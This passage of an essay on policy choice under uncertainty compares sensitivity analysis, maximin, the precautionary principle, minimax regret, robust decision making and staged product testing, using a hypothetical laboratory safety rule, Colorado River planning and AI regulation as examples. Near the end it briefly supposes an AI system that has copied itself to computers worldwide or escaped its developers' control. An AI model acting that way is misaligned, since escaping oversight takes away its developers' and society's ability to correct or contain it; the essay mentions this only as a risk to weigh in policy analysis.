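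The 2003 version of Circular A-4 requires American agencies to carry out a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules whose yearly benefits or costs reach $1 billion, which would include the laboratory rule. Fraas and Lutter (2011) count this among the most significant changes from the White House's earlier guidance. *On the value of formal assessment of uncertainty in regulatory analysis* (Jaffe and Stavins, 2007) found that agencies had rarely done this. That was only four years after the requirement began, so practice may have improved since.

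The circular also tells agencies to balance thoroughness against the limits of what their analysts can do, and an agency short of staff or time can use that to justify a less thorough analysis. Some effects are never given a number, so a sensitivity analysis can't vary them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* criticises agencies for describing effects only in words when they could have used available evidence to value them.

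### Finding the disagreement that matters

Defenders of sensitivity analysis say that it disciplines judgement by showing people which of their disagreements affect the decision. Bates's survey gives some support to this. Respondents who considered themselves experts gave higher answers overall, and multiplying their averages gave 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. The widest gap was over whether an AI that had gained some power could go on to disempower humanity, which the experts put at 76% and the whole group at 57%. Substituting the experts' answer for that step alone raises the group's total to about 25%, which accounts for a little over half of the difference, not almost all of it as Bates said. Still, people who had been arguing about the chance of doom could see that they should spend much of their time on whether anyone could contain such a system.

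The EPA's alternative estimates for its 2026 vehicle repeal similarly showed, for a real rule, what readers would have to believe about oil prices or car buyers for the repeal's benefits to exceed its costs. The estimates did not change the decision.

The method faces a harder test when each side runs its own analysis. Suppose the supporter and the sceptic both simulate the laboratory rule, using the same formula and the same ranges for *e* and *L*. Each allows *p* to be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, but the supporter's range is centred on 1% and the sceptic's on 0.01%. The rule is worth having in 92% of the supporter's simulations and about 0.5% of the sceptic's. Both have followed the recommended method and can truthfully say that they tested thousands of combinations.

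The two officials' Sobol indices are identical. The index for *p* is 20% in both analyses, the same as for *e* and *L*, because it depends on how wide a range is relative to its centre. Neither official would learn from their own report that they disagree only about *p*.

A shared simulation would show the two officials that learning *p* is worth far more than learning *e* or *L*. If the ministry gives equal weight to 1% and 0.01% for *p* and keeps the ranges for *e* and *L*, learning *p* is worth about $920 million a year, compared with about $19 million for *e* or *L*. To get that result, the ministry has to ask the rule's critics for their figures before it runs the simulation. It also has to decide how much weight to give each side's figure, which the officials will also disagree about.

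## Can a rule be chosen without agreeing on the probabilities?

Decision theorists have proposed several ways to choose a policy without deciding how much weight to give each value of *p*. The policymaker lists what might happen under each option, judges how good or bad each outcome would be, and compares the lists.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

The most cautious of these methods, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner imagines two offers with unknown odds. With the first, you either receive $100 or get shot. With the second, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin favors the second offer, and few people would disagree.

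Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks when governments should reason this way. The political philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made the most sense when choosers can't estimate the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. But Sunstein points out in a footnote that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already judged its probability.

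Sunstein's main objection to maximin is that safety usually costs a lot. A government that eliminated the worst case from AI would also give up large gains in money and health. A society that faced many possible catastrophes of unknown probability could also go bankrupt trying to prevent them all, with nothing left for an ordinary disaster that had a 90% chance of happening.

Some economists object that maximin requires infinite risk aversion, because its followers would sacrifice anything to avoid a tiny chance of disaster. Sunstein rejects this because people who don't know the probability don't know that it is tiny. Others, including Milton Friedman, denied that such ignorance exists, arguing that every choice implies some probability. Sunstein replies that someone could infer probabilities from how his dogs react to mysterious noises, but that wouldn't show that the dogs know how dangerous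 the noises are. He accepts, though, that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%.

Sunstein's own conditions for using maximin concern the size of the stakes. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, their possible gains are similar, and caution costs little. If a new technology might gain $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, maximin would require a ban, but Sunstein thinks a regulator could sensibly allow the technology. *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020) had called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, though attractive in four situations. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend eliminating the worst case anyway.

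A regulator can often check Sunstein's conditions without knowing *p*. Applying maximin to the laboratory rule is still awkward, because the advice depends on how the analyst measures the outcomes:

| What the analyst compares | Worst case with the rule | Worst case without it | Maximin's advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected gain or loss from the rule, a year | $1.9 billion loss | No gain or loss | Reject |
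| Expected cost of pandemics and the rule, a year | $92 billion | $100 billion | Adopt |
| Actual cost in the worst year | $10.002 trillion | $10 trillion | Reject |

The last row counts against any measure that makes a pandemic less likely without ruling it out, because the worst case is still possible and the government would also have paid for the measure. Closing every laboratory would rule out a pandemic, so by the same reasoning maximin would recommend closure at any yearly cost below $10 trillion.

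### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties express caution less formally. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* (Cato Institute, 2002) distinguishes a weak version of the precautionary principle from a strong one. Under the weak version, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing about serious threats. Few people object to this version, and it doesn't specify how much governments should do.

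The strong version requires those who propose an activity to prove that it is safe, even if the possible harm is neither serious nor irreversible. The laboratories could hardly prove this, because their safety record is far too short.

Sunstein's best-known criticism is that the strong principle forbids every course of action, because precautions have risks too. Closing the laboratories might delay a vaccine against a natural pandemic, so the principle would count against both closing them and keeping them open. Similarly, strict rules on genetically modified crops might deprive very poor people of cheap and nutritious food. Supporters can reply that a government should guard against whichever danger is greater, but comparing the two usually requires probabilities. People who feel able to act on the principle have probably noticed only one of the risks, and their prior beliefs may explain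 which one.

### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed a less pessimistic rule, minimax regret, in 1951. An option's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If *p* is 0.01%, the laboratory rule loses $1.9 billion a year, so the regret from adopting it is $1.9 billion. If *p* is 1%, the regret from rejecting it is the lost gain of $8 billion. Under minimax regret, the minister should therefore adopt the rule, because the largest regret from adopting is smaller than the largest regret from rejecting. Unlike maximin, minimax regret gives the same result whether the analyst counts the rule's expected gains or the total expected cost of pandemics.

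Now suppose the ministry considers 0.1% the highest believable value. The rule then loses at least $1 billion in every case, so rejecting it can never cause regret and the advice reverses. If the lowest value stays at 0.01%, the ministry should adopt the rule only if its highest value is above 0.39%. Nobody has assigned probabilities to the values on the list, but whether the list includes 1% still depends on how plausible the people choosing the values find it.

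Minimax regret implicitly gives the two extreme values equal weight here. The minister adopts the rule because the possible gain of $8 billion is larger than the possible loss of $1.9 billion, and a minister who considered the two values equally likely would do the same. Sunstein calls the assumption of equal probabilities "essentially arbitrary," yet minimax regret leads to the same choice with that assumption left unstated. Values between the two extremes have no effect. If a hundred experts said 0.1% and one said 1%, that one expert's estimate would determine the choice.

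Critics of the rule can also add scenarios. If they include the chance that the rule prevents a trillion-dollar discovery, at an expected cost of $10 billion a year, the largest regret from adopting the rule rises to $11.9 billion and the ministry should reject it.

Adding an option that minimax regret rejects can also change which of the other options it recommends. Suppose an official suggests scrapping the existing safety rules, which would save $8 billion a year but double the risk. That would gain $7 billion if *p* is 0.01% and lose $92 billion if it is 1%. Minimax regret rejects the suggestion, but the regret from adopting the new rule if *p* is low is now $8.9 billion, because it is measured against scrapping the existing rules. The largest regret from leaving things as they are is still $8 billion, so minimax regret now advises against the new rule.

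### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a more elaborate approach, robust decision making. They start with the policies and look for the circumstances in which each would fail, whereas analysts usually try to agree on what will happen before choosing the best policy. Lempert (2025) says in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions.

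The people who disagree start by listing their goals, the policies they might adopt and the things they are unsure about, and agree on a model that connects them. Analysts then run each policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures. A computer searches the results for the few conditions that best separate the futures in which a policy meets its goals from those in which it doesn't. The participants compare the policies' strengths and weaknesses, design new ones that avoid the worst failures, and test those the same way. The new policies are often adaptive, which means they specify what to do now, what signs to watch for, and what to do if those signs appear.

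For the laboratory rule, the computer would find that the rule fails whenever *p* × *e* is below 0.02%, which the officials already know from break-even analysis. The search for better policies is more useful. One candidate is to keep the inspections and drop the ventilation, which gives up a fifth of the rule's effect and saves four fifths of its cost. The table shows each option's regret in billions of dollars a year:

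| Option | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 0 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Full rule | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Inspections only | 0.32 | 0 | 0.4 |

Inspections have the smallest maximum regret whether or not the ministry includes 1% in its list, so removing that value no longer reverses the advice. A sceptic who was sure that *p* was below 0.09% would still reject inspections. Everyone else could accept them without agreeing on *p*, and could agree to add ventilation if inspectors found that laboratories were much worse than expected.

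Prior beliefs can still enter through the choice of futures, even when that choice looks neutral. Analysts often call a policy robust if it does acceptably in most of the futures they test. Suppose they test 1,000 values of *p* between 0.01% and 1%. If they space the values evenly, the full rule is worth its cost in about 81% of the futures. If they space them evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%, it is worth its cost in only 35%.

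*Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* examines this problem using four ways of choosing possible futures for water users in the Colorado River Basin. It warns that choices that seem neutral contain assumptions about how far conditions can vary and whether they vary independently. These assumptions can affect which uncertainties seem most important and which policies seem most robust.

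### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. From 2010 to 2012, the federal Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river studied its next fifty years, with help from RAND. They combined many possible patterns of rainfall and river flow with six forecasts of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. A model simulated the river month by month until 2060. Among other goals, planners wanted to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the main reservoir for the lower states, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

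Existing policy failed the lower states when the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The historical record contained such conditions, so even a planner who distrusted climate models had reason to take the danger seriously. Other failures appeared only in futures based on climate projections.

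The participants assembled four packages of measures. One emphasised reliable supply, another emphasised the environment, a third combined all the measures in those two, and a fourth included only the measures they shared. In each simulation, planners started the next measure on the list when reservoir levels or recent flows fell below set limits. If supply declined, Lake Mead was critically low in the fewest years under the reliability package and the combined package, which cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The environmental package protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year.

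No package did best in every future, but some measures were useful in most of them. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) lists saving water in cities and on farms and removing salt from groundwater among the options that consistently helped. The states and the bureau then developed the measures that planners were least likely to regret.

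Some evidence suggests that the exercise changed minds about method. The bureau first hired RAND to find out whether robust decision making would be useful, then adopted it for the study. A decade later, *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (2022) still recommended such methods for the basin, citing a drought longer and more severe than expected. The evidence that anyone changed their view of the future climate is weaker, because people who supported the same conservation measures may have kept expecting very different amounts of rain.

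Evan Bloom, one of the RAND researchers, later modelled how a planner's beliefs might change. His planner starts with a 50% chance of declining supply, 25% of a severe decline and 25% of something milder. In one simulation the decline is severe, and by 2040 she has ruled out the milder futures but still isn't sure how bad the decline will be. Bloom found that if the chance of a severe decline is about 30% or more, the study's measures probably aren't enough, and the basin needs bigger changes such as new water pricing or markets. The planners could agree on conservation without a probability, but they would need at least a rough one to decide on the bigger changes.

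### Testing in stages

An adaptive policy works best if a government can arrange to learn something early. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this problem over two periods, with many households and one AI developer who is more optimistic than the rest of society. In the first period, the developer can release a product to everyone or to a limited group, and a larger group makes it more likely that people will learn how harmful the product is. In the second period, the developer can release it fully or withdraw it.

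The developer has two reasons to release too much. It expects little harm, and it suffers only a small share of any harm that spreads through society. Economists often recommend taxing an activity by the damage it does, which would deal with the second reason but not the first.

Suppose a product is worth $100 a year to each of a million people, and the developer can charge them that much. Society thinks the product is equally likely to do no harm or to do $300 million of harm a year, so it expects a net loss of $50 million a year. The developer puts the chance of that harm at one in fifteen. Even if it had to pay for all the damage, it would expect to keep $80 million a year and would release the product. A tax set in advance could correct for this optimism, but the government would have to know what the developer believes, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be worried.

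A test avoids the need to agree on the probabilities. Trying the product on 10,000 people for a year has an expected cost to society of $500,000. If the test shows whether the product is harmful, society can release the product if it is harmless and withhold it otherwise, for an expected gain of $50 million in each later year. The regulator only has to limit the test and decide what happens afterwards, and can do both without knowing what the developer believes.

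Guerreiro and colleagues prove that such a policy achieves the best possible outcome in their model. The regulator allows immediate release when uncertainty about harm is low. When uncertainty is high, it sets the size of the test, then approves or withdraws the product depending on what people have learned. The policy still works when developers can't pay for all the damage they cause. Financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" for trying new products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach.

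The result depends on strong assumptions. "Best" means best according to society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If society greatly overestimates the risk, the regulator will block useful products even when it follows the best rule by this standard. The result also assumes that withdrawing a product released early prevents any further harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot that helps fraudsters, but not for an AI system that has copied itself to computers around the world.

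The test must also be able to detect the harm. A year with 10,000 users might show how often people misuse a product, but it would provide almost no evidence about a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of catastrophe. The same problem applies to the laboratory rule. Suppose the ministry applies it to 50 of the 100 laboratories, which would otherwise have about ten serious accidents a year, and the rule prevents one of those ten. An average difference of that size would take about fifty years to stand out from chance.

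Prior beliefs still matter in the model because they determine whether the regulator requires a test, but evidence from the test can outweigh them. *Radical Optionality* argues more broadly that governments should keep their options open by building the capacity to oversee AI before they know what it will do. One of its stated assumptions is a real possibility that, within ten years, AI will transform society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Someone who rejects that assumption has less reason to support building the capacity now.

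### Policies that help even if the risk is negligible

Narayanan and Kapoor also want measures that don't depend on forecasts of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they advise governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are helpful on balance "even if the risk is negligible." They reject restrictions on AI development. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they recommend reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient, or better able to withstand and recover from harm.

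The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) gives examples of measures that would help against attackers whether or not they use AI. Governments could help hospitals, schools and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems, and pay security experts who report faults. They could also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. The paper argues that restricting access to AI models would gain only a few months, because freely available models are not far behind the best ones.

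Taken strictly, the test of whether a policy would help even if the risk were negligible gives the same answer as a cost-benefit analysis with *p* set to zero. The laboratory rule fails because it costs $2 billion, even if it also prevents $1.5 billion a year of ordinary infections and lost working time. Inspections alone would pass if they prevented enough of these losses to cover their $400 million cost. But a rule that cost slightly more than its everyday benefits would fail even if the yearly chance of a pandemic were 10%. The test is a good way to find policies that sceptics and worried people can both support, but failing it is a poor reason to reject a policy.

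One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay accepted their advice and asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Screening DNA orders, a resilience measure, makes a biological attack harder but would do little about an AI system that had escaped its developers' control. People who think such an escape likely will regret a policy limited to resilience, and those who think it nearly impossible will regret a long pause in development.

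Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions may do harm even if the risk is high. If a government relies mainly on keeping powerful models out of the wrong hands, a breakthrough that makes them cheap to train could leave society badly unprepared. That is a good argument against restricting models without also building resilience, but a government could do both.

### The burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on the liberal democratic principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Those who want restrictions must therefore justify their risk estimates and answer the suspicion that these are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor would apply the same scrutiny to low estimates only if people began using them to justify restrictions.

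Their 2026 essay makes the burden of justification a matter of degree. A measure needs stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The laboratory rule responds to a harm that may never have happened, but it restricts the people whose accidents would cause it, and a ministry could adopt it in the normal way. A law that made AI companies wait before using new models would be similar if the danger were that they might lose control of their own systems, but it would need more justification if the danger were misuse by criminals.

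When nobody can produce good evidence, the side with the burden of proof loses. The sceptic wins if supporters of the laboratory rule must prove that *p* is above 0.2%, and the supporters win if the laboratories must prove that it is below 0.2%. Either default leads to the policy that one side's prior belief already favoured. A neutral default is hard to imagine because doing nothing is also a policy.

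There are still reasons to prefer one default that don't depend on *p*, such as freedom, whether people could undo a mistake, and who can produce the evidence. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and effective partly because they are the ones who can run the trials. AI companies know much more about their systems than regulators do, so a government could require them to test for particular dangers and publish the results. Companies could meet that requirement, but requiring them to prove that their systems will never cause a catastrophe would amount to a ban.
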